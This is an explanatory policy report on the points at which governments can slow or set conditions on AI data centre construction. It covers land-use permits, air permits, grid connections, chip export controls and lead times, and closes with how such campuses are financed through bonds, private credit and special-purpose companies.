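# When Governments Can Act on the Expansion of AI Infrastructure: Financing, Chips, Permits and Power

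## How an AI data centre comes into being, and who can stop it

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest use as much electricity as a city. Before a site can run any models, its developer needs money, land, permits, a power supply and tens of thousands of chips, and others have the right to refuse nearly all of these. Governments therefore get several chances to slow the expansion of AI infrastructure, attach conditions to it or stop parts of it. Each chance has a window, the period in which an authority knows of a project and can still change it. The window closes at a commitment point, after which stopping or altering the project becomes very costly or legally difficult.

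Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) expect their combined capital spending to reach up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. That total includes spending unrelated to AI. In the third quarter, the first four together spent 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle have also made commitments worth more than $3 trillion for leases, buildings, energy and equipment, some of them running for decades, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), in *Big technology companies allocate $3 trillion to AI spending*. Even if a government acts now, much of the spending for the next few years will already be under contract.

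### From forecast to first model

Stargate Abilene in Texas, a site that the developer Crusoe planned for the use of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an idea of what goes into one project. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its cost at $32 billion and its demand for electricity at about that of Seattle, on a plot of 875 acres. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that follows such sites through satellite images and permit filings.) In rough order, these are the stages of a large project and the bodies that can refuse or set conditions:

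| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Utility regulator | Reject a utility's plan to build for demand that may never come |
| Financing | Lenders, financial supervisors, foreign-investment reviewers | Refuse a loan, limit banks' exposure, block a foreign stake |
| Land | Zoning board or planning commission | Reject or amend the site plan |
| Emissions and water | Air and water regulators | Set limits, withhold permits |
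| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator, utility regulator | Charge for upgrades, set rates, make the site wait |
| Chip orders | Export-control agency | Refuse a licence for shipment abroad |
| Construction | Building inspectors, courts | Halt work |
| Energisation (first power to the computers) | Utility | Withhold power until the site meets its terms |
| Training and use of models | AI regulator, where one exists | Require reports or tests, restrict a model |

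A project begins with the developer estimating how much compute (processing capacity, mostly in the form of chips) it will need to train its next models and serve its customers. The local utility has to estimate how much electricity the developer will really use, because developers sometimes file speculative or duplicate requests for power. According to industry insiders cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay.

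Financing comes next, though it is rarely arranged all at once. Hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres, long had plenty of their own cash to draw on, but it is running short. Of the five companies above, only Microsoft took in more from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 than it spent on capital investment, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some are looking to borrow or raise more. Borrowing brings in lenders, who can write conditions into the loan. It also brings in financial supervisors, who can limit how much of this risk banks take on, although they do not approve individual data centres. Developers who rely on debt often have to secure it in advance, so a delay at a later stage can force them to renegotiate or cause the deal to collapse.

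Decisions about land use fall to local officials who may never have dealt with an AI company. In June 2026 the planning commission of Allen Park, Michigan, denied the site plan for a 26-megawatt data centre after postponing the vote three times (Cunningham, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*, 2026). In October the commission of Van Buren Township, also near Detroit, approved Google's plan for a 1-gigawatt site, with nearly forty times the capacity. House called that vote the last major permitting hurdle before construction (*Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*, 2026).

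At Abilene the developer wanted on-site gas turbines, which need an air permit. The initial permit came within two weeks of the application. Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach such limits within a few hours. Developers therefore mostly keep diesel for emergencies.

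On-site generation, meaning power plants at the data centre itself, also strengthens the developer's bargaining position. A grid connection (Americans say interconnection) links a large electricity user to the power network under a contract. The utility or grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the load and may ask the developer to pay for upgrades. The plan at Abilene was to start on gas and connect to the grid later for more power. A developer who can already run some of its computers can more easily wait for a connection, so the utility loses some of its leverage.

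Chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost, and the chips usually arrive last. The first chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, reached Abilene in June 2025. US export controls did not apply to that delivery because they cover shipments abroad. Sending the same chips to the Persian Gulf could have required a licence from the Commerce Department. Late delivery keeps a project easier to stop than its budget suggests, because the developer may not yet have spent most of the money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this to change if operators lock in longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

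By December 2025, an estimated 100,000 chips were running at Abilene on more than 200 megawatts of the 1.2 gigawatts that Crusoe planned. The site had been energised, but most of its capacity was still to come. Stages of development often overlap like this. In New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon built a very large site for the AI developer Anthropic, construction and air permitting went ahead at the same time.

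Overlapping stages made things harder for Saline Township, Michigan. Builders were already at work on a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI when a new permit request involving the Saline River came up (Braddock, *Saline River at center of permit request*, 2026). By then the estimated cost had passed $43 billion (Braddock, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*, 2026), up from an original $4.8 billion. The township board could still grant or refuse a tax abatement that the company wanted. It approved one but capped it at the original project cost (Lee, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*, 2026).

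A zoning board or an air regulator learns little about what a data centre's chips will compute. That is a matter for an AI regulator, if the country has one. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to notify the federal government before a very large training run and to share the results of safety tests. The order gave the government no power to block a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An AI regulator can also work through the companies that rent out chips, which know who their customers are.

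Few of these authorities can end a project for good, since a developer rejected by one town can try another, but many can delay it. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for a 100-megawatt American site, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, which is more than the site would lose if electricity prices doubled. They call their conclusions tentative, and their revenue estimates depend on guesses about future chip prices. Still, the comparison suggests that a body with no formal veto can ask for substantial concessions in return for a quick decision.

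### Different aims, different moments

Some people who want governments to act on data centres aim to protect residents and electricity customers from noise, exhaust, water use and higher bills. The site's design determines most of these effects, so the useful time to act is before the board approves the site plan and the utility signs the connection contract. At Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, the operator ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits, so the exhaust began before the permits limited it.

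National security officials care more about who holds advanced chips, and in which country. The best time for them to act is before the chips are shipped, because once the chips are abroad, an American agency depends largely on the owner and the host government to find out what happens to them. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted countries into tiers, partly by their security relationship with the United States, and set each tier's access to chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025.

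The third aim is to limit dangerous AI. A model that could help somebody design a new pathogen does not yet exist at the time of the zoning hearing, so nobody there can know about it. After its release it may be too late to act, because anyone who copies or steals the trained model can run it on relatively few chips, out of sight. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that rules on the use of AI need to be accompanied by rules on its development. It adds that a model can do harm while its developer still uses it only internally. The most useful times to act on this aim seem to be when deciding who gets the chips and, later, between the chips' arrival and the end of training. If a township refuses a data centre out of fear of dangerous AI, the data centre will probably be built in another township.

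### Collingridge's dilemma

Limiting dangerous AI in advance is difficult for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car, which Croy retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cars had become very hard to change.

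Technologies become hard to change in this way partly because other technologies come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many. People come to depend on them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how constituencies with an interest in keeping a technology build up around it. For data centres, these include townships that count on the tax revenue and the roughly 3,000 workers on the Abilene site in July 2025.

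Collingridge also looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list long lead time, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A gigawatt data centre has the last three, but it takes only about two years to build, less than the nuclear power stations Collingridge studied. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build generously in case demand grows, customers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Utilities that build for every data centre request could end up in the same circle.

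Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some ability to predict the harm, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. For example, people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the motor car in 1908.

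Croy seems right in the case of data centres. Engineers can estimate exhaust, water use and grid load from the plans, but it is much harder to foresee what a model trained at the finished site will be able to do. The dilemma is therefore a serious obstacle to overseeing dangerous AI but a fairly small one to protecting residents.

### Why hardware gives governments a hold

Even before anyone knows what AI models will do, an authority can find out where the chips are and who holds them, which helps it keep its ability to act later. The best-known case for governing AI through hardware, made by Sastry and colleagues in 2024, rests on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

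Large AI sites are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and rows of outdoor cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. They have become harder to hide since 2024, when a large AI supercomputer drew dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since then. But by September 2026 its database covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Sastry and colleagues note that some sites may be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts. Epoch AI says it often does not know for sure who is using the compute. The 2023 executive order addressed part of this gap by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters.

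Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. While one user occupies a chip, another cannot use the same capacity. But once somebody has published an algorithm, anybody can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Inspectors can also count chips and look up how fast each type works, so a law can set a clear threshold, which would not be possible for a research team's talent. The supply chain depends on a few firms. In 2024, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI. A government with influence over one of these firms can affect data centres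 all over the world.

The argument has weak points, several of which Sastry and colleagues raised themselves. Training will be harder to detect if developers learn to spread it across many smaller sites. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without needing a large data centre. Controls on compute can also expose private or commercial information and give too much power to whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues therefore proposed exempting small-scale computing and using controls only against risks that justify acting before harm occurs.

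## How long each stage takes, and how long governments take

Renting a few hundred AI chips takes days at most, while a new factory to make such chips takes four or five years. Between these extremes, the lead time (the time between ordering or starting something and having it ready for use) rises with the size of the investment. Epoch AI estimated it for six kinds of project, mostly from what companies had managed by 2025:

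| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

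The half-year figure for buying chips comes from cases such as Meta's expansion of a research cluster by 10,000 chips. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because the machines, mostly from ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the manufacturer then has to install them and reduce the share of faulty chips.

The estimates for the largest projects are somewhat optimistic. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have taken two to six years, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it expected AI companies to get past some of the usual obstacles. For Meta's Hyperion site, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, it gave a lead time of four to five years.

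The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion. That range covers four tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Epoch AI calls this its best guess, but elsewhere in the same article it uses eight months and says the true figure could be four months.

Epoch AI predicted from these numbers that compute growth would soon slow. Investors do not know what AI will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the revenue from each step before paying for the next. If each step takes longer to build, they wait longer to see that revenue. OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 because of the longer lead times.

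It also gave reasons why this might not happen. Investors could find evidence of future returns before a model is on sale. Companies can shorten lead times by spending heavily at the start, or by applying for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its Colossus site in 122 days. Even if growth in total computing power slowed, a developer could keep making its training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of its chips. A slowdown in construction would therefore do little at first to ease concerns about dangerous AI.

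### Growth has not slowed yet

Spending on compute has sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies for which the best figures are available. It is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, Epoch AI reports.

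Investors have also departed from the prediction's assumptions, because lenders were willing to lend against revenue that did not exist yet. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that programme. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

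Worldwide figures are less dramatic. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Most of that drop came before the prediction and followed the rush set off by ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 chip. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

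The prediction could still come true later, since the effect is supposed to get stronger as projects get larger. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that chip production can accelerate much without dramatic changes in the economy. The list of planned sites may also show growth slowing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. On the same list, the record rises from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. However, the list leaves out sites where construction hasn't started, and a fast builder could still restore the earlier pace. Governments should not count on long lead times to slow the companies down.

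### From ground-breaking to one gigawatt

Large AI sites take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site.

To get these figures, Epoch AI tries to date when construction starts at each site, when the site first operates and when its total power reaches one gigawatt. The start of construction is fairly easy to date because land clearing shows up on free satellite images, which arrive about every three days unless clouds block the view. Outsiders usually cannot see when a building first draws power, so Epoch AI assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing the server racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment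 is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits until it appears before counting the building as operational. Company statements help only partly, since some companies call a site operational when it has power and others when the chips are working.

Analysts also have to estimate power. They count the cooling units outside the buildings and the fans on each unit, then calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. In theory the result could be wrong by a factor of two, but where Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the estimates with other evidence, such as a known number of chips, they are between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI has made larger mistakes. It once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

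A site can get its first power long before it reaches a full gigawatt. In the June 2026 list, Colossus 2 goes from no working chips at the end of February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in mid-October, less than eight months later. The same step was due to take about 18 months at OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates and about 27 months at Google's in Fort Wayne, Indiana. These intervals are rough, because a site's first entry in the list does not always mark the start of construction.

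Some of Epoch AI's forecasts can now be checked. In November 2025, it expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. In June 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. Those figures cover only the computers and their network, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent. The first two sites have therefore clearly passed one gigawatt and Abilene probably has, though Epoch AI did not expect Abilene to be complete until November.

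The other two sites seem to have missed their dates. Epoch AI's current ranking puts Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, at 636 megawatts, or at most about 950 with overheads. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is not in the top five, which puts it below 473 megawatts before overheads. In June Epoch AI had listed Prometheus as the world's largest site by compute, so it has probably revised its estimate or changed which buildings it counts. An authority that plans around such dates should allow for errors of several months, mostly delays.

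### Transformers, turbines and power lines

Electrical equipment often takes longer to obtain than the buildings take to construct. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives approximate procurement times for a large site. The main transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use, take 36 to 52 months. High-voltage circuit breakers take 12 to 57 months, battery systems 9 to 15, and small gas turbines 18 to 24. The grid connection takes 48 to 60 months.

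Large gas turbines are harder to get. When the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, looked at the market in 2025, GE Vernova, the world's biggest manufacturer, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Developers can instead combine many small machines. Ghosh and colleagues describe a set of six small turbines and twenty gas engines that delivers 340 megawatts. Three such sets would run a one-gigawatt campus, with no reserve capacity.

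New transmission lines take even longer, at four to eight years in advanced economies, according to Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*. The Institute for Progress gives an average of ten years in the United States, with some lines taking more than twenty. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. Wu and colleagues also cite an estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data centre capacity that companies plan to open by 2030.

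How long a developer waits depends very much on the place. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, compare the time from planning a data centre to connecting it:

| Place | Years from planning to connection |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 |
| Frankfurt, London, Virginia | 7 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Singapore | 4 |
| Sydney | 3 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 2 |

The wait in Dallas may lengthen. The city has 1,800 megawatts of data centres in operation and 10,000 planned, a proportionally larger increase than in Virginia, where the wait is already seven years. Equipment has also become scarcer. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, cited by Song and colleagues.

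### The slowest remaining step

Many of these steps run at the same time, so the whole project takes less time than the sum of its steps. The opening date depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which engineers call the critical path. Every step outside it has some slack, which is how long the step can be delayed without delaying the opening.

Suppose that the buildings take 24 months and the transformers take 44. The finished buildings would then wait 20 months for the transformers, so a township that holds up the buildings for six months does not delay the site's opening, though the developer may pay more for labour or interest. Only a delay of more than 20 months would push back the opening. Some finished data centres are in fact waiting for a grid connection, according to Song and colleagues, who put typical construction at 18 to 36 months and the grid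 operator's part of the work at 5 to 10 years.

The same decision therefore has different effects in different places. In Amsterdam, a planning board could take an extra year to review a site plan and hardly delay the project, as long as grid work continued. In Dallas, where building and connecting take about equally long, a delay in either is likely to delay the whole project.

Developers try to keep the slowest steps from delaying a site's opening. Ghosh and colleagues propose opening a site in phases. In the first 24 months, the developer prepares the land, puts up the first buildings and runs them on gas turbines and batteries. The main transformers are in place by about month 36, but the site isn't connected to the grid until between months 48 and 60. The developer then keeps some of the turbines for emergencies. Under this plan, the opening date depends on the turbines, so an air regulator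 who has to approve them gains influence at the expense of the grid operator.

### When a project becomes visible

The earliest signs of a project that a government can act on are the least reliable. Companies announce sites, file for permits and ask utilities for power long before they build, and many of these plans come to nothing. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. That would leave about a quarter of the announced electricity demand.

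Permit files are better evidence. An application to run backup generators usually gives their number and size, and often includes the address, the owner and a plan of the buildings. Epoch AI has also found useful details in a tax abatement agreement and in a grid operator's list of new customers. But some local governments do not put permits online, and companies change their plans after filing.

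Once land clearing begins, anyone with access to satellite images can follow the work. After reading about Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, in the *New York Times*, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognised the buildings because they looked like those in Indiana. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation help to tell a data centre from a warehouse.

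Satellite images can also correct what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public statements with images of two sites, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. It concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines or permits alone. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that such images are of limited use because they show neither the type nor the number of chips. That is true, but an authority doesn't need this information to check whether a building is under construction.

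Some AI projects have no visible start. Prometheus began in 2017 as an ordinary data centre, and Meta converted it to AI use in early 2025, according to GlobeSt, so anyone watching for a ground-breaking would have missed the change. Smaller sites are also easy to miss. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has begun, and it estimates that its database covers only about half of the world's AI compute. A government can find more projects, and find them earlier, if it requires developers to report their plans or if its agencies share the applications they already receive.

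### How long governments take

Some government decisions take a few weeks, while others take longer than the construction of a typical gigawatt site:

| Kind of decision | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | European Union's AI Act: proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | 39 months |
| Agency-style rule | North American reliability standards for large electricity users: task force set up August 2024, work due to continue to the end of 2027 or beyond | 40 months or more |
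| Environmental review | US federal reviews, average for 2010–2018 | About 54 months |
| Executive order | US Executive Order 14110: signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | In force at once, for 15 months |
| Local vote | Allen Park, Michigan: site plan denied June 2026 | One meeting, after three postponements |

The standards in the second row come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the technical rules that keep the grid stable. Its procedure is similar to a government agency's, although it is not one. NERC can also act more quickly by issuing an alert, which recommends steps to companies already under its rules. Ghosh and colleagues expected an alert in May 2026, 21 months after the task force began. They think grid connections are unlikely to get much faster within two to three years, so they advise developers to plan to open without a grid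 connection.

A president can issue an executive order quickly, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Executive Order 14110 lasted 15 months, which is less time than most gigawatt sites take to build, so a developer who dislikes an order may keep building and wait for the election.

Local bodies can act within weeks if they are ready, but they often are not, because the application is the first of its kind. The planning commission of Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on an Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", GlobeSt reports. Others impose a pause to give themselves more time. In 2026 a utility authority near Detroit suspended the water supply to one data centre for 12 months, according to Song and colleagues.

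### When a window is long enough to use

An authority can use a window only if the time between learning of the project and the commitment point is longer than the time it needs to decide and enforce. Let V be the month in which the project becomes visible to the authority and C the commitment point for the stage in question. If the authority needs D months to decide and E months to enforce the decision, the condition is:

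C − V > D + E

The following table assumes a campus that draws its first power 12 months after ground-breaking and reaches one gigawatt after 24, which fits the sites described above. The latest date for ordering each item is the date when the developer needs it minus its lead time. The lead times for power equipment come from Ghosh and colleagues. The lead time for chips is nine months, which includes six months to buy them and the three months that Epoch AI assumes between sale and use.

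| Item | Lead time in months | Latest order for first power (month 12) | Latest order for one gigawatt (month 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 48–60 | 36–48 months before ground-breaking | 24–36 months before |
| Main transformers | 36–52 | 24–40 months before | 12–28 months before |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 | 6–12 months before | 0–6 months after |
| Batteries | 9–15 | 3 months before to 3 months after | 9–15 months after |
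| Chips | About 9 | 3 months after | 15 months after |

If the site becomes known only at ground-breaking, V is zero and every stage dated before ground-breaking has closed. By then the developer has ordered the turbines for the first buildings, the planning board has normally approved the site plan, and lenders have committed money to at least the first phase. An air regulator may still have a decision to make, since construction and air permitting went on at the same time at New Carlisle.

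How long the utility has to set conditions on the grid connection depends on when the developer applies. For the campus to run on grid power by month 24, the developer must have applied two to three years before ground-breaking, so the time to set conditions has passed or soon will. If the developer applies only at ground-breaking, the connection arrives between months 48 and 60, when the campus has been running at full size on its own turbines for two or three years. The utility then has plenty of time to set conditions, but the developer has much less need to accept them.

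When construction begins, chips are the main stage still open. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of computing power at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. More than two-thirds of the cost may therefore depend on orders that the developer can still change, unless it signed for its chips years ahead.

An authority has 15 months to act on the last chips. A statute that took as long as the AI Act would arrive in month 39, and rules that took as long as NERC's would arrive even later, more than a year after the campus was complete. An executive order might just be fast enough. If officials needed three months to write it and three more to enforce it, they would be too late for the first buildings' chips but would have nine months to spare for the last ones. The order would also need a legal basis for controlling chips inside the country, which American export controls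 do not provide.

Learning of the project earlier helps more than deciding faster. If the authority sees the application for a grid connection 24 to 36 months before ground-breaking, it has 39 to 51 months until the last chip order. That is enough for a statute if enforcement is quick and the application came early. But if Uptime Institute is right, most of the power in such early proposals will never be used, so a legislature would be debating many data centres that will never be built.

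An existing rule avoids this problem because officials only have to apply it to the new case. At Abilene, the initial air permit took two weeks. Slow legislation can therefore work well for later projects even when it comes too late for the ones that prompted it. If a statute takes 39 months and a campus takes 24, any campus that breaks ground in the first 15 months of the debate is finished before the law takes effect, and any that starts later is still under construction.

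The legislature also has to write rules for sites much larger than any that exist when it begins. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, as Epoch AI has measured since 2024, it will be about fifteen times as high at the end of a 39-month debate as at the beginning. A threshold that covered only the largest site in the first draft could by then apply to many ordinary data centres.

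## Acting at the financing stage

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a large AI campus costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, compared with $38 billion in the cost model used above. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and land, buildings, labour, power and cooling equipment account for the other $14 billion. The cost is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes overheads. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. It forecasts that American projects will need $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which would be a larger share of the economy than the railroad or electrification booms took.

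### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers' own cash no longer covers the full expansion of AI infrastructure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than four times as much in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. He projects that in 2026 they will, for the first time, spend more than their operations bring in.

They borrow much of the difference. The five companies issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. These figures come from Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, in which the finance lecturer Stefan Hepp also estimates the size of each kind of AI debt:

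| Kind of debt | Who or what repays the lender | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' corporate bonds | The company, from any of its income | $520 billion |
| Project and data centre loans | One site, from its tenant's payments | $250 billion |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds) | Depends on the deal | $200 billion, a rough estimate |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | The income from particular assets | $60 billion |
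| Specialist computing companies' loans secured on chips and other assets | The borrower, or the sale of the chips | $35 billion |

About half of this debt is corporate bonds, and a company can usually spend the money it raises from them on anything. A government could attach conditions to a loan for one site, but it would be hard to attach them to a bond that isn't tied to a particular site.

Many of the newer deals use a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one set of assets. Investors put in some money, the company borrows the rest and builds the data centre, and a hyperscaler rents it. The rent repays the debt. Because the hyperscaler usually holds only a minority stake, most of the debt stays out of its accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing". (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an institution in Basel that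 serves central banks.)

A special-purpose company can own chips as well as buildings. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created one to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips. Their supplier, Broadcom, has promised to cover the shortfall if they sell for too little. Chicago Booth points out that this promise is weak because a slump that stopped AI developers from paying would also hurt Broadcom.

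Many of these loans depend on a long-term compute contract, in which a customer promises to pay for capacity, sometimes whether or not it uses it. A developer with little money of its own can show this contract to a lender. The contract's value depends on its terms, since a ten-year contract gives the lender little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days.

### Meta's Hyperion deal

In October 2025 Meta sold most of its unfinished Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. The funds took 80 percent of a joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20 percent (Meta 2025).

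Blue Owl's funds promised to pay roughly $21.6 billion of the approximately $27 billion in development costs, and Meta promised to pay $5.4 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Bond investors, including PIMCO and BlackRock, supplied part of the money. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

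Meta will rent the whole campus once it is built, for four years at first, with options to extend. Leases for such large sites normally run for at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. Meta wanted the shorter term because it does not know how much compute it will need for training in the long run. In return, it gave the venture a guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions apply, it must pay an amount that depends on the value of the campus at that time, up to a cap.

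The two owners were committed once they signed, but Meta could still decline to extend the leases. If the leases start in January 2028, when Epoch AI expects the first phase to operate, the earliest Meta can leave is early 2032. The decision to buy chips was also still open. The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for just one gigawatt would cost more than that.

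Thousands of construction workers were already on the Hyperion site when Meta announced the financing deal, which weakens the argument that governments should act on finance because it comes first. A supervisor who first heard of the project through the bond sale would have been too late to influence where it was built, but still early enough to influence what went inside.

### The cancelled expansion at Abilene

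OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe dropped a planned expansion at Abilene that would have added nearly a gigawatt to the site's original 1.2 gigawatts. According to an essay in the magazine Palladium, they had already drawn up the papers and secured the financing, but negotiations stalled in the first half of 2026. OpenAI revised its forecasts and found that the expansion no longer suited its needs.

The main campus still serves OpenAI. Crusoe paid for it partly with two construction loans from lenders led by JPMorgan, the first for $2.3 billion and the second, for the second phase, for $7.1 billion. These lenders relied on Oracle as the eventual owner of the computers and on OpenAI as the tenant. The expansion depended on the same two companies, and Palladium argues that nobody had arranged what would happen if OpenAI changed its mind. For example, no contract fixed what a departing customer would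 owe, and the developer had no market where it could resell the capacity.

A project can therefore have secured financing and still not be committed. Until the customer is bound, a government may still be able to change the project, but it may also spend months negotiating conditions for a site that nobody will build. The customer had more influence over the expansion than any lender, so a rule for AI developers might have more effect than a rule for the banks that finance them.

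### What financial supervisors said in 2026

Central banks grew more worried about AI debt over the year. In January *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS paper (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), still judged the risks to financial stability moderate. In March other BIS economists warned that trouble could spread through banks' credit lines to special-purpose companies and through hyperscalers' guarantees. By June the BIS was pointing to the amount of AI funding that came through loosely regulated private credit, according to *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026). In October *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that the share of long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals was still rising.

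The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. FSB (2026) lists high valuations of AI investments and weaknesses in private credit among the reasons.

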